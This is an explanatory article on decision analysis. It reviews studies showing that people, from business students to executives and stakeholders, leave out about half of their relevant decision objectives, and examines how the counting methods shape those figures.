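# People's failure to list their own objectives before a decision

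## Objectives, and how a partial list can mislead a decision

Decision analysis is a branch of management science that helps people make hard choices. An analyst asks what the person wants to achieve by making the decision, sets out the options, and compares them on one aim at a time. Analysts call these aims objectives and the options alternatives. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of someone planning a summer holiday, who may want to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep the cost down. Analysts usually write an objective as a verb with an object, such as "minimize effort" or "maximize safety" (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, 2010).

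People may have trouble listing what they want from a decision, even before they have to compare alternatives. When Bond and colleagues asked business students to list their objectives for decisions such as choosing a degree program, the students left out nearly half of the objectives they later ticked as relevant on a prepared list. How much such omissions matter depends on how people use their objectives to decide.

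### Means objectives and fundamental objectives

A fundamental objective matters for its own sake in the decision at hand, while a means objective matters only because it helps to achieve something else. The same words can express either. As Bond and colleagues point out, "increase my knowledge" is a means to "increase my salary" for people who take a course solely to improve their chances of a pay rise. For people who enjoy knowing a subject well, it is fundamental. Nobody can tell which it is from the list alone without asking the person why the objective is there.

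The objectives also depend on the scope of the decision. A chapter-by-chapter summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*, a 1992 book by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, gives his example of the US Environmental Protection Agency and carbon monoxide. The agency could aim to reduce emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or the illness it causes. Each aim is a means to the next. Each broader aim also allows more alternatives, since the agency has more ways to reduce illness than to reduce emissions.

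The distinction between means and fundamental objectives matters when someone adds up scores. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, warns that scoring both amounts to double counting. An engineer who scores each pipeline route for environmental damage, and again for leak prevention, has largely counted one benefit twice.

### Where the concern comes from

The worry that people lose sight of their own reasons is much older than decision analysis. In September 1772 the chemist Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin for advice on an important personal decision. In his reply, Franklin declined to say what Priestley should do and offered a method instead. Franklin thought that hard cases are difficult chiefly because the reasons for and against are "not present to the Mind at the same time". People think of one set, then another, and whichever set is out of mind has no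 influence. His remedy began by dividing half a sheet of paper into two columns with a line down the middle.

Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the subject its modern form in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which set out the mathematics of trading one objective against another and treated identifying objectives as a separate step. *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Kusumastuti and John, 2024) cites that book for the claim that failing to consider all relevant objectives is a leading cause of poor decision outcomes.

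Keeney's *Value-focused thinking* (1992) proposes working out objectives first and looking at alternatives afterwards. Keeney complained that most writing on decisions began too late, after somebody had already settled the problem, the alternatives and what counted as a good result. He put the case to managers in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. The usual habit, which he called alternative-focused thinking, is to find some alternatives and only then ask how to judge them. Keeney thought this was backward, because alternatives are worth having only as ways of getting what one values. In one of his examples, people drafting air pollution standards had usually concentrated on parts per million of various pollutants, but the people affected would also have raised health, visibility and jobs.

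### The additive value model

The standard way to turn a list of objectives into a choice is a weighted sum:

v(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is the score that alternative *a* earns on objective *i* alone, and wᵢ is the weight of that objective. Adding up the weighted scores for every objective on the list (Σ) gives v(a), the overall value of the alternative. The person should pick the alternative with the highest total.

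Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, argues that people can answer a question like "how important is cost compared with size?" but that the question is meaningless. The weight on an objective measures the value of a swing, meaning an improvement from a stated low level to a stated high level on that objective. A sensible question for a job seeker would be something like whether they would rather go from the worst salary on offer to the best, or from the longest commute to the shortest. An objective can therefore matter a great deal to someone and still carry little weight, as salary would if all the salaries on offer were within a few hundred dollars of each other.

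Scores on separate objectives can be added up only under a condition called preferential independence, which means that how a person ranks outcomes on some objectives does not depend on the levels reached on the others. Smith and Dyer (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, trace the condition to Keeney and Raiffa and agree that an additive function exists when it holds throughout the list. The condition fails for a house buyer Morton describes, who would like a park nearby, and also a swimming pool, but who cares much less about the pool if there is a park. Giving points for both would overrate a house that has both. The solution is to replace the two objectives with what the buyer wanted from each, somewhere to exercise. So when scores can't be added up, an objective may be missing from the list, and the summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* reports that Keeney draws the same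 conclusion.

Other cases need a different formula. Health economists, for example, multiply length of life by quality of life, because zero extra days of life have no value, however good the person's health would be.

### Two jobs

Suppose a person has two job offers, A and B, and cares about four things: a high salary, learning on the job, a short commute and job security. The person scores each job from 0 to 10 on each objective and gives each objective a weight. The last column of the table shows B's score minus A's, multiplied by the objective's weight.

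| Objective | Weight | Job A | Job B | Weighted gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.3 | 9 | 6 | −0.9 |
| Learning | 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Commute | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | +1.2 |
| Security | 0.2 | 3 | 8 | +1.0 |
| **Total value** | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 | +1.3 |

The sum is 2.7 + 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 5.5 for job A and 1.8 + 1.8 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 6.8 for job B, so job B is better by the person's own standards.

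Now suppose the same person lists only salary and learning, and weights them equally. Job A scores (9 + 6) / 2 = 7.5 and job B scores (6 + 6) / 2 = 6. The arithmetic is correct, and the person takes job A. No choice of weights would put job B ahead, because job A is better on salary and equal on learning. *Smart Choices*, a general reader's guide that Keeney co-wrote, warns against this sort of error, such as an unbalanced decision that considers finances but ignores personal fulfillment.

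The last column shows how large an omission has to be before it changes the choice. With the full list, Job B leads by 1.3 points. If the person forgets only the commute, B still leads by 0.1, and if they forget only security, it leads by 0.3. If they forget both, A leads by 0.9, because both objectives favor B. These figures keep the original weights. Scaling the remaining weights back up to a total of 1 widens the gap but cannot change which job leads.

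With more alternatives there are more ways to go wrong. Morton works through a choice among five imaginary houses, judged on cost, closeness to the city center, character and size, with weights of 1, 0.85, 0.3 and 0.5. House 2, a good all-rounder, wins. Removing one criterion at a time and redoing his sums changes the winner in three cases out of four. Without cost, House 1 comes first. Without closeness, House 3 does. Without character, which has the smallest weight, House 3 beats House 2 by 145 points to 143. Removing size doesn't change the result. A buyer who forgets to list character also has no reason to prefer House 2 to House 5, which matches it on the other three criteria but has no character.

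A partial list starts to harm a decision before anyone adds up scores. Bond and colleagues note that a person who overlooks an objective may also ignore information about how the alternatives differ on that objective. A job seeker who never wrote "commute" has no reason to look up the trains or ask whether job A allows two days a week at home.

This arithmetic shows that real decisions can go wrong in this way without the person noticing, but not how often they do. There is some direct evidence for organizations. Bond and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Paul Nutt, who found that firms often judge strategic alternatives on too few criteria and that a wider set led to better decisions.

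### When an omission does no harm

In the example, the person could have left learning off the list without changing the result, even though no objective has a higher weight than its 0.3. Both jobs score 6 on learning, so job B leads by 1.3 points with or without it. Morton's rule for building the list is to include no criterion for an objective that does not distinguish the alternatives, however strongly people feel about it.

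Leaving learning off the list is safe only as long as the alternatives stay the same. Suppose there is also a job C, which scores 6 on salary, 10 on learning, 8 on commute and 6 on security. On the full list, job C beats job B by 7.6 to 6.8. With learning missing and the other weights unchanged, it loses by 4.6 to 5.0.

Keeney and Raiffa proposed a "test of importance" for deciding whether an objective belongs on a list, which is to ask whether leaving it out could change the best course of action. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues suspect that analysts rarely use the test because answering it mentally is demanding and prone to error. They tried a more systematic version on a completed planning exercise near Zürich, where ten stakeholders had weighed thirteen ways of handling wastewater against nineteen objectives. All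 thirteen alternatives scored the same on one objective, keeping biocides out of the groundwater, so it could not affect the ranking.

Marttunen and colleagues then removed six other objectives that looked dispensable, including efficient energy use and fewer unnecessary road works, and recalculated each stakeholder's results. The top alternative changed for only one of the ten stakeholders, whose first and second alternatives swapped places. For seven stakeholders, the top three stayed exactly the same.

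This is good evidence that a list can lose nearly a third of its objectives and still lead to the same choice, but it is weaker evidence that forgetting a third of them is harmless. The analysts had the full list and data on how every alternative performed, and they picked out the objectives that seemed to matter least. Someone who forgets objectives hasn't screened them this way. At least one objective in the Swiss case did affect the ranking. When the analysts started from equal weights and varied the weight on saving households' time between zero and a quarter, the leading alternative fell at one point to fourth place.

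### What a good list looks like

Simon and Siebert's *ChatGPT vs. Experts* restates nine properties that Keeney said a set of fundamental objectives should have. The set should be essential (it includes only what people must consider to find the best alternative), controllable (the choice can affect each objective), complete, measurable, and operational (people can get the information they need to score the alternatives). It should also be decomposable (people can judge each objective separately and then combine the results), nonredundant, concise, and understandable.

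A complete set of objectives includes every consideration that might reasonably affect the choice, which makes it harder to keep the set concise. Marttunen and colleagues warn that beyond a certain point, more detail distracts people from the objectives that matter most and makes the weights less reliable. Completeness doesn't require listing everything a person could want. The job seeker needs "commute" because the two jobs differ on it, but can leave out "have a pleasant canteen" if both canteens are equally bad.

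Completeness is also the hardest of the nine properties to check, because reading a list carefully can reveal a duplicated or badly worded objective but not a missing one. When Simon and Siebert graded sets of objectives against them, judging redundancy took some knowledge of the field but no second list. To judge completeness, they had to rely heavily on objectives that experienced analysts had already published for the same kind of decision. A person choosing between two jobs has no such list to compare with.

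## Three studies of what people leave out

To tell whether a list of objectives is complete, an analyst needs something to compare it with. In the three studies of *Generating Objectives*, Bond and colleagues used a longer, prepared list for the comparison and got usable answers from 160 business students.

### The procedure

The three studies shared four steps:

1. Each student writes down every objective that matters to them in the decision, without help.
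2. The student reads a master list, which is a prepared list of objectives that might apply to the decision, and ticks all those that matter to them.
3. The student compares the two lists. Wherever a ticked item means the same as something they wrote, they mark the match. Bond and colleagues call this step mapping.
4. The student ranks or rates the importance of the objectives they ticked.

A ticked item that matches something the student wrote is a self-generated objective. A ticked item with no match is a recognized objective, because the student said it mattered only after seeing it on the master list. The self-generated share is the part of the total that the student produced alone:

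self-generated share = self-generated / (self-generated + recognized)

Suppose a student choosing a business school writes down "live near my family", "grow as a person" and "avoid my old classmates". On the master list, the student ticks "geographic location", "personal growth potential" and "availability of electives". The first two ticked objectives match ones the student wrote down, so they are self-generated. Electives matches nothing the student wrote, so it is recognized. The self-generated share of the ticked objectives is two thirds. The wish to avoid old classmates isn't counted because nothing on the master list matches it.

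The students did the matching themselves, so the researchers did not have to guess what a phrase like "good location" meant to the person who wrote it. A student who had written the same objective in three different ways could match all three to one item, which then counted once. A student could also match one very broad objective to several items, and each of those counted.

### Choosing a business school

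In Study 1, 84 full-time MBA students from eight universities on the US East Coast took part during an annual charity event. Bond and colleagues asked them to imagine they were planning to take an MBA and had not yet picked a school. The first page had 19 blank lines for objectives. The next page had a master list of 28 items, which the researchers had compiled by brainstorming and talking to former MBA students. The exercise took about 15 minutes, and 62 students completed it correctly.

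These students wrote down 7.4 objectives on average. Nobody wrote more than 14, so no one ran out of lines. They then ticked an average of 13.6 items on the master list, of which 6.0 (44%) were self-generated and 7.6 were recognized.

The students then ranked their ten most important objectives. On average, 4.0 of the top ten and 1.4 of the top five were recognized objectives. One student in ten had not written down their top-ranked objective, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. The 71% sounds worse than it is, because even a person with an 80% chance of writing down each important objective would miss at least one of five about two thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

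The researchers worried that the timing of the ranking might have biased it. The students had just marked which objectives they had come up with themselves, so they might have ranked those higher to look competent, or because they assumed that whatever came to mind first must matter most. Or they might have noticed how much they had missed and overrated the objectives they had only recognized.

In Study 2, Bond and colleagues therefore put about a week between the two tasks, which should have made it harder for students to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. They gave the exercise to 102 students on a weekend executive MBA program, who at first only circled their ten most important objectives. Each student later received an e-mail listing the ten and ranked them. The master list had grown to 31 items because the researchers added three objectives that several students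 in Study 1 had written in, such as school ranking and alumni support.

Seventy students gave usable answers. On average, they had written down 5.9 objectives and ticked 14.3, of which 6.6 (46%) were self-generated and 7.7 were recognized. This time, 35% of students had not written down the objective they ranked first, and 79% had left out at least one of their top five.

The share of students who ranked a recognized objective first rose from 10% to 35%. Bond and colleagues think the week's delay removed a bias in favor of the students' own objectives, which would make the results of Study 1 conservative. But careless ranking could also have caused the rise. Recognized objectives made up 3.8 of the ten that students circled, so ranking the ten at random would put a recognized objective first about 38% of the time, very close to the observed 35%. Either the recognized objectives in the top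 ten mattered about as much as the others, or the students' rankings a week later were mostly noise. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because no student ranked the same objectives twice.

### An internship nobody had chosen yet

Students in the first two studies had already chosen a business school, and they wrote their lists in one sitting. Study 3 was about a decision people had not yet made, and it gave them much more time. Bond and colleagues worked with a university's career center to e-mail about 250 first-year MBA students while most of them were interviewing for summer internships. Anyone who had already accepted an internship was ineligible. The 33 who signed up received $20 each and entry into a drawing for a $100 gift certificate.

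The e-mail asked the students to think several times over the coming week about which objectives mattered to them in choosing an internship, and encouraged them to consult other people. They got a reminder after about three days. At the end of the week they sent in their lists, which the researchers combined with their own analysis into a master list of 29 objectives, including "compensates me well", "is challenging" and "allows me to meet interesting people". A few days later each student received the master list and their own, and did the ticking and matching.

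The 28 who finished the study ticked 14.8 objectives on average. They had written down 6.8 of these and missed 7.9.

| Study | Decision | Usable answers | Items on master list | Self-generated | Recognized | Self-generated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business school, already chosen | 62 | 28 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44% |
| 2 | Executive program, already chosen | 70 | 31 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 46% |
| 3 | Internship, not yet chosen | 28 | 29 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 46% |

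Students who had a week to reflect did no better on this measure than the executive students who wrote their lists in class. The week may still have helped, because the decision and the master list were different, and no comparison group listed internship objectives without the extra time.

The shares in the table are calculated from group averages, so they can differ from a typical person's share. If one student wrote down 8 of 10 relevant objectives and another wrote down 4 of 20, the group averages would be 6 of 15, or 40%, but the average of their individual shares would be 50%.

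In their abstract, Bond and colleagues say that participants omitted "nearly half" of their relevant objectives. The averages were slightly more than half, between 54% and 56%. "About half" is a fair description of all three studies, because recognized objectives reliably outnumbered self-generated ones only in Study 1. In the other two, the difference was small enough to be chance.

### How much the missing objectives mattered

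The harm from missing half of one's objectives depends on how important the missing ones are. Bond and colleagues conclude that the omitted objectives were almost as important as the ones people wrote down. Their three studies support this conclusion to different degrees.

The rankings from Study 1 give the least support to the idea that people omit objectives as important as the ones they list. Recognized objectives, which students ticked on a list but had not written down themselves, made up 56% of everything they ticked. If these had been as important as the rest, they should have filled about 2.8 of the top five places, but they filled 1.4. They should also have ranked first for more than half of the students, but did so for only a tenth. So the students were much better at writing down their most important objectives than their less important ones, unless they favored their own ideas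 when ranking. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that the study gave "a mixed picture", since participants had produced most of the objectives they cared about most.

In Study 2, the recognized objectives in the top ten had an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for the self-generated ones, where 1 is the most important. The difference is small but statistically reliable. It probably understates the real gap, because it excludes objectives that missed the top ten. On average, only 3.8 of the 7.7 recognized objectives made the top ten. About 5.4 would have done so if importance were unrelated to whether people had thought of an objective themselves.

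Study 3 has the best measure, because the students rated every objective they had ticked. They did this about five days after the matching, on a scale from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important). Self-generated objectives averaged 7.4 and recognized ones 6.8. The gap of 0.6 is small, but if the two kinds of objective mattered equally, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one sample in a hundred.

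Bond and colleagues added two items to each student's rating list to help interpret the scores. One was a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", which was not on the master list and had not been mentioned by any student. Anyone rating everything highly would have rated it highly too. It averaged 2.9, so the students were evidently reading what they rated.

The other was a baseline objective, "helps me improve my communication skills", which was on the master list but had been ticked by only five students. It served as an example of a sensible aim that most of them could do without, and it averaged 4.7. Self-generated objectives scored 2.7 points above this baseline, and recognized objectives, which the students had left off their own lists, scored 2.1 points above it.

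Both checks have limits. The bogus objective appeared only at the rating stage, so it is evidence that students rated carefully but little evidence of how carefully they ticked. A stricter test would have put a few implausible objectives on the master list and counted how many people ticked them. Each check also used only one item, and another sensible but unpopular objective might have scored 4 or 5.5.

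The ratings in Study 3 are good evidence that people leave out objectives they consider important, but they come from only 28 people. The larger Study 1 suggests that people usually do list their most important objective.

### Was it laziness?

The simplest alternative explanation is that people didn't try very hard. Writing objectives on blank lines takes much more work than ticking boxes, and the students at the charity event could leave sooner by finishing quickly.

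Bond and colleagues reply that if low effort were responsible, the students who listed the fewest objectives should have recognized the most, producing a negative correlation. In Study 1 the correlation was 0.18, not reliably different from zero. They add that almost every student listed some objectives outside their own top ten, which suggests that people kept going after they had covered the essentials.

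The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Some students care about more things than others, so they will write more and tick more. That raises the correlation and could hide a real effect of effort. A student who rushed through the blank lines may also have rushed through the master list, with the same result.

Study 3 provides better evidence on whether people leave out objectives because they lack time. The students had a week, a reminder, a small payment and a real decision to make, and their self-generated share was still 46%. The researchers could not know how much of the week anyone spent thinking about internships, but lack of time is very unlikely to explain the result.

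Later work by the same team suggests that laziness plays a larger part. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond and colleagues asked another group of MBA students to review their lists of internship objectives. Students who were given no other prompt added 0.55 objectives on average, while those who first read that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives added 2.77. In a separate survey about buying a poster, 36% of the students who gave a usable explanation for what they had missed said they hadn't thought enough.

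People can therefore list more objectives than they first write down, and many stop too early. But the students who read the warning started with about 6.4 objectives and added 2.77, for a total of roughly 9, while the students in the 2008 internship study ticked nearly 15. Written and ticked objectives are not exactly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that extra effort recovers only some of the objectives people leave out.

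### Were people trying to look thorough?

Bond and colleagues consider it improbable that the students' own lists were accurate and that they ticked extra items on the master list only to seem thoughtful. They point out that the participants were anonymous, and argue that nobody would give a high importance rating to an objective they had ticked for show.

The appeal to anonymity isn't very convincing, because in Studies 2 and 3 each student received a personal e-mail containing their own objectives and so had reason to think that someone could connect them with their answers. The importance ratings are a stronger reply, especially since the same students gave the bogus objective a low score. Students also ticked only about half of the master list (49% in Study 1, 46% in Study 2 and 51% in Study 3), and someone trying to impress a researcher would have little reason to stop there.

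A milder version of the objection is harder to dismiss. The instructions in Studies 1 and 2 asked which objectives were relevant, and a person can honestly call an objective relevant without caring much about it. That would raise the number of recognized objectives even if nobody was trying to impress. It would also fit the finding that only about half of the recognized objectives reached the top ten. Separately, the master list might create a want that the person did not have before, and the importance ratings cannot be used to tell whether it did.

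### Had the decision already been made?

Students who have already picked a business school may misremember how they made the decision. For instance, they may list their school's strengths to justify their choice.

Bond and colleagues considered asking about past decisions a conservative test, since people who have recently made a choice should know what mattered in it. They also argue that a wish to defend the choice might distort what people reported, but would not explain why the objectives they wrote down differed from the ones they ticked. It might explain the difference, though, if a student wrote down only what their own school does well, then saw "availability of electives" on the master list and admitted that it had mattered too.

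The results from people who had not yet decided are more persuasive. The internship students in Study 3 had no choice to defend, and they missed about as many objectives as everyone else. The 2010 paper directly compares 154 students who were still looking for an internship with 141 who had recently chosen one. The undecided students listed 6.55 objectives on average and the decided ones 6.22, which is not a reliable difference. The researchers could not randomly assign students to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, with nearly 300 students and such similar averages, hindsight is the least supported of the rival explanations.

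### Matching the two lists

Students did their own matching, and some were too generous. One student in Study 3 had written that an internship should have "a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" and matched this to an item about interacting with senior managers. Another matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. Bond and colleagues accepted all such matches. Each doubtful match counts a recognized objective as a self-generated one, so they argue that the true shortfall is larger than the one they report.

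They support this with a few examples, and did not have independent judges redo the matching. Students could also have made the opposite mistake, by failing to connect a broad objective with all the items it covered. The master list in Study 3 gave them plenty of opportunity. Among its 29 items were these five:

- "Improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers"
- "Enhances my resume"
- "Could lead to a full-time offer from that firm"
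- "Is a job that I would like to do full-time after graduation"
- "Provides information to help select a job after graduation"

A student might write "help me get a good job when I graduate" and tick all five items. If the student matched the objective to all of them, the self-generated share for these items would be 100%. If the student matched it only to the closest item, the share would be 20% and four objectives would count as missed, even though the student wanted the same things. The instructions allowed one objective to match several items, and some students must have done so, since the executive students in Study 2 ended up with more self-generated objectives (6.6) than they had written down (5.9). It is unknown how many students matched their objectives to every item that fit.

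The share therefore depends on how finely the researchers divide the master list, as well as on what people forget. Wyss, Inauen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, used eight broad goals and counted a goal as self-generated if a participant had written anything that belonged under it. The self-generated share was 82%. The setting and participants also differed, so the counting rule may not explain the whole difference, but broader goals are bound to make lists look more complete.

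### Objectives missing from the master list

The researchers' list can also be incomplete. In Study 1, the students wrote an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on it. Bond and colleagues left these out of the main count so that they could compare everyone on the same set of items, and they point out that there were few.

Counting all 1.8 as relevant objectives that the students produced alone would change the result a little. The self-generated total would rise from 6.0 to 7.8 and the overall total from 13.6 to 15.4, raising the self-generated share from 44% to 51%. The problem should have been smaller in Study 2, where the researchers added the objectives that several people had written in, and in Study 3, where they drew on the participants' own lists.

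A longer master list lowers the share of relevant objectives that people wrote down themselves, because each added item is one they might tick without having written it. No list can contain everything that matters to everyone, so there is no single correct denominator. The 2008 figures can show only that people left out about half of the relevant objectives when the master lists had around 30 items.

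### How far the results extend

All three samples were small and came from business schools. Of the 219 packets, 59 (27%) were unusable: 22 of 84 in Study 1, 32 of 102 in Study 2 and 5 of 33 in Study 3. Most of the students who returned these had skipped a step or filled it in wrongly. If they were less careful people, they might also have written shorter lists, in which case the reported shortfall is too small. But they might also have ticked fewer items, which would have reduced the shortfall. Study 3's sample was narrowed further because only about 13% of the students invited took part.

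The small samples make some findings less certain than others. The test statistics imply that the average number of recognized objectives in each of the first two studies is accurate to within about 1.3 either way, so there is little doubt that students like these miss many of their objectives. But the 10% who missed their top objective were only about six people, so the true figure could easily be 5% or 20%.

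None of the studies measured whether the omissions led anyone to choose a worse school or internship, as Bond and colleagues say themselves.

The same researchers repeated the exercise in their 2010 paper and got similar results. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic ticked an average of 21.9 objectives, of which they had written down 9.6 (44%) without help. A group of 158 MBA students had written down about 51% of the objectives they ticked, although some had been shown category headings or sample objectives.

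Tests by other researchers are more informative because they use different participants and different master lists. Sin, Murphy and Lamas (2019), in *Goals-Based Financial Planning*, tested the idea on people's reasons for investing. All three worked at the investment research company Morningstar at the time. Their participants were 409 non-retired adults from a nationally representative American survey panel, of whom 307 gave usable answers.

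Each person first named and ranked their top three investment goals. The survey then mixed those three into a master list of 17 common goals, such as "to buy a house" and "to care for my aging parents", and the person ranked the combined list. About 26% then put a different goal first. Half changed at least one of their top two goals, and 73% changed at least one of their top three.

Because the combined list included people's own goals, one that the researchers hadn't thought of could still rank first. The same was true in Study 1, where students could rank unmatched objectives they had written in. Unlike in Study 1, Sin and colleagues used a keyword program to match similar goals, so someone who moved from "retirement" to "to feel secure about my finances in retirement" did not count as having changed. The matches therefore didn't depend on how generously participants judged them, though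 a keyword program can make its own mistakes.

The percentages are not directly comparable with those from the business students. The investors could name only three goals, so there is no way to calculate the share of objectives they generated themselves. Bond and colleagues also counted a top objective as missed only if the student had not written it down at all, whereas an investor who moved their own second goal to first place would count as having changed. About 27% of the investors with a new top goal had clarified a general idea into a more specific one, for example from "grow wealth" to feeling financially secure now.

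The study also had no group that ranked its goals a second time without seeing the master list. People often give somewhat different answers when asked the same thing twice, so some of the 26% would probably have changed their top goal anyway. The study is still useful evidence that the problem extends beyond business students, since a quarter of a broad sample of adults put a different goal first within about eight minutes.

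*Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019) reports the nearest independent test of the original procedure. The 71 stakeholders, who were involved in Swiss wastewater planning, consistently missed objectives they later considered important.

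## Executives, public planning and maternity care

Haag and colleagues surveyed Swiss stakeholders online about five decisions on regional wastewater systems. Without help, the average person came up with 3.3 objectives. The researchers tested three kinds of help: giving people categories as cues, asking them to take other stakeholders' perspectives, and showing them a master list. Only the master list made a substantial difference, raising the average to 12 objectives.

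These averages suggest that people wrote down roughly a quarter of the objectives they ended up with. The share is 28% if the 12 includes what they had already written, and 22% if it doesn't. Both figures are rough, but well below the 44% to 46% for the business students, who were thinking about their own careers.

The stakeholders did better on breadth. The 3.3 objectives they listed unaided fell into 2.9 categories, so they tended to name one per category. With the master list they reached 5.3 categories. They had therefore covered about 55% of these categories unaided, around twice the share of individual objectives they had listed.

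Wyss and colleagues, who used the method to study maternity care, mention two more results from the wastewater study. About 11% of the stakeholders failed to list their most important objective, close to the 10% in the first student study. The stakeholders also rated the objectives they had thought of themselves as significantly more important than the ones they recognized.

### Twelve executives and a pooled list

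Alongside their student studies, Bond and colleagues described a case from the disk drive maker Seagate Technology, which was building a software business in the mid-1990s by buying other firms. Keeney (1999) explains in *Developing a Foundation for Strategy at Seagate Software* that after more than a dozen acquisitions, Seagate needed to turn these firms into one company with a common vision. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, including Seagate's chief executive and several former owners of the acquired firms. He prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and other groups, then sent each a written list to correct and extend.

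Keeney combined the answers into 39 specific objectives under eight headings. The 12 executives each named 14.17 of these on average, or 36%. The shortest list had 8 objectives and the longest had 23.

The executives' objectives overlapped less than one might expect from people running the same company. The two most common, "build integrated software" and "sustain growth", each came from nine of the twelve executives. Three objectives, including being a good corporate citizen, came from one executive each.

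Bond and colleagues describe the 36% as the share of objectives that the executives "later recognized as relevant". This is a generous reading, because the executives only agreed as a group that Keeney's combined list represented what Seagate Software wanted to achieve. They did not each tick the objectives that mattered to them, as the students had. An executive can accept "recognize achievement" as a sensible aim for the company without having forgotten it earlier, or without caring much about it.

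The 36% therefore measures how much of the group's list one member supplied, whereas the student figures compare what each student wrote with that student's own list. When items they didn't tick are counted too, the students wrote only 21% to 23% of the master list. By this measure the executives did better than the students, as expected after an hour of prompting.

The 36% figure is right only if every executive cared about all 39 objectives, so the true share that executives came up with themselves could be much higher. If each had cared about only half of the 39, roughly the proportion of the master list that students ticked, the average would have been 14.17 out of 19.5, or 73%.

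A pooled list also gets longer as more people contribute to it. If Keeney had interviewed only one executive, that person's list would have contained 100% of the pooled objectives.

### Broad goals and narrow ones

The executives look more thorough when one counts headings instead of specific objectives. On average, they named at least one objective under 5.16 of the eight headings, or 65%. This figure comes from the same interviews as the 36% figure.

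In an invented example, someone looking for an apartment writes a list of her objectives, then ticks 20 items on a detailed master list. Nine of the 20 match something she wrote.

| Broad goal | Written down unaided | Recognized on the master list |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low rent, small deposit | Low heating bills, no agency fee |
| Location | Short commute, near friends, near shops | Near a park |
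| Comfort | Quiet, plenty of daylight, good kitchen | Warm in winter, own washing machine |
| Safety | Safe street | Solid locks, working smoke alarms |
| Flexibility | None | Short notice period, right to sublet, pets allowed, option to renew |

Her self-generated share is 9 out of 20, or 45%. If the master list had contained only the five broad goals, she would have matched four of them and scored 80%, even though she wanted and forgot the same things.

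A coarse list usually gives the higher score, but not always. If all nine objectives she wrote had been about location and comfort, she would still score 45% on the detailed list but only 40% on the coarse one, because she would have missed three of the five goals. Her coarse score is lower when her omissions leave out whole areas than when they are scattered. Missing a whole area is probably worse. Someone who has written "short commute" will look at a map and may notice the park, but may not read the lease if she has written nothing about flexibility.

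In the maternity study, Wyss and colleagues recruited 21 people in Switzerland: seven women with a body mass index of at least 30 before pregnancy, nine midwives and five obstetricians. Each participant silently wrote down goals for childbirth care, then added any others they considered important from a master list of 18. The researchers later sorted all the goals into a coarse list of eight fundamental ones. On average, participants had produced 4.33 of these eight unaided and recognized another 1.05 from the master list.

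The scoring was lenient. One of the eight goals, a positive psychosocial experience of care, covered nine of the 18 items on the master list, including privacy, dignity, being well informed and freedom from stigma. A participant who wrote down any one of the nine got credit for the whole goal, even if she did not realize that the other eight mattered until she saw them on the list. All 21 participants got credit for this goal, and none was counted as having "recognized" it from the list, because the scoring made that almost impossible.

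The researchers' choice of denominator matters as much as how finely they divide the list:

| Setting | What people produced | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Written unaided | Everything the same student ticked | 44–46% |
| Business students | Written unaided | The whole master list | 21–23% |
| Seagate, 39 objectives | Named in an interview | Everything anyone named | 36% |
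| Seagate, 8 headings | Named in an interview | Everything anyone named | 65% |
| Maternity care, 8 goals | Written unaided | Everything the same person wrote or ticked | 82% |
| Maternity care, 8 goals | Written unaided | All eight goals | 54% |
| Maternity care, 8 goals | Written or ticked | All eight goals | 67% |

The large gap between the headline figures, 82% for the maternity participants and 36% for the executives, comes mostly from how the researchers counted. The fairest comparison is between 67% and 65%, the shares of eight broad areas that the average person in each group covered with some help. These figures are so close partly by luck, since nobody designed the two sets of eight areas to match.

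How finely someone divides a list of objectives also directly affects their decisions. Marttunen and colleagues review experiments on "splitting bias", in which people give an objective more or less total weight depending on whether it appears as one item or several, even though the information is the same. If the apartment hunter has four lines about cost and one about safety on her list, she may give cost more total weight than if it were a single item.

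### Whether means count

Bond and colleagues counted both means objectives and fundamental objectives. Wyss and colleagues counted only fundamental goals, but they asked why each goal a participant listed was important in the decision and gave credit for the fundamental goal it served. This rule makes lists look more complete, because a participant who wrote only "avoidance of cesarean birth" would get credit for the broader goal of letting labor and birth follow their natural course.

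The Seagate figures suggest that ignoring means altogether could have the opposite effect. Three of the eight headings, including "develop product standards" and "hire and retain best employees", concern what the software company needed from its parent, its employees and its own units. The other five concern what it should do for customers, employees, shareholders, society and Seagate. The executives named 43% of the possible pairs under the first three headings but 26% under the other five.

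The headings don't separate means from ends perfectly. "Have significant profits", for instance, comes under the company's own units. But most of the objectives under the first three headings look like means, and the executives were better at naming means than ends. Counting only ends would probably have lowered their score.

Half of the executives named no objectives under the customer heading, although Keeney's questions covered customers. However, six executives named "understand customer needs", which Keeney had filed under the software units. People can therefore appear to have missed a whole category because of where the analyst put the items.

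### What was on the list, and who was asked

One of the eight maternity goals, low physical strain for staff, was not on the master list. One participant thought of it, and the other 20 could not tick it. If all 20 had ticked it, the average number of recognized goals would have risen from 1.05 to 2.0. The share of goals that participants generated themselves, calculated from the group averages, would have fallen from about 80% to 68%.

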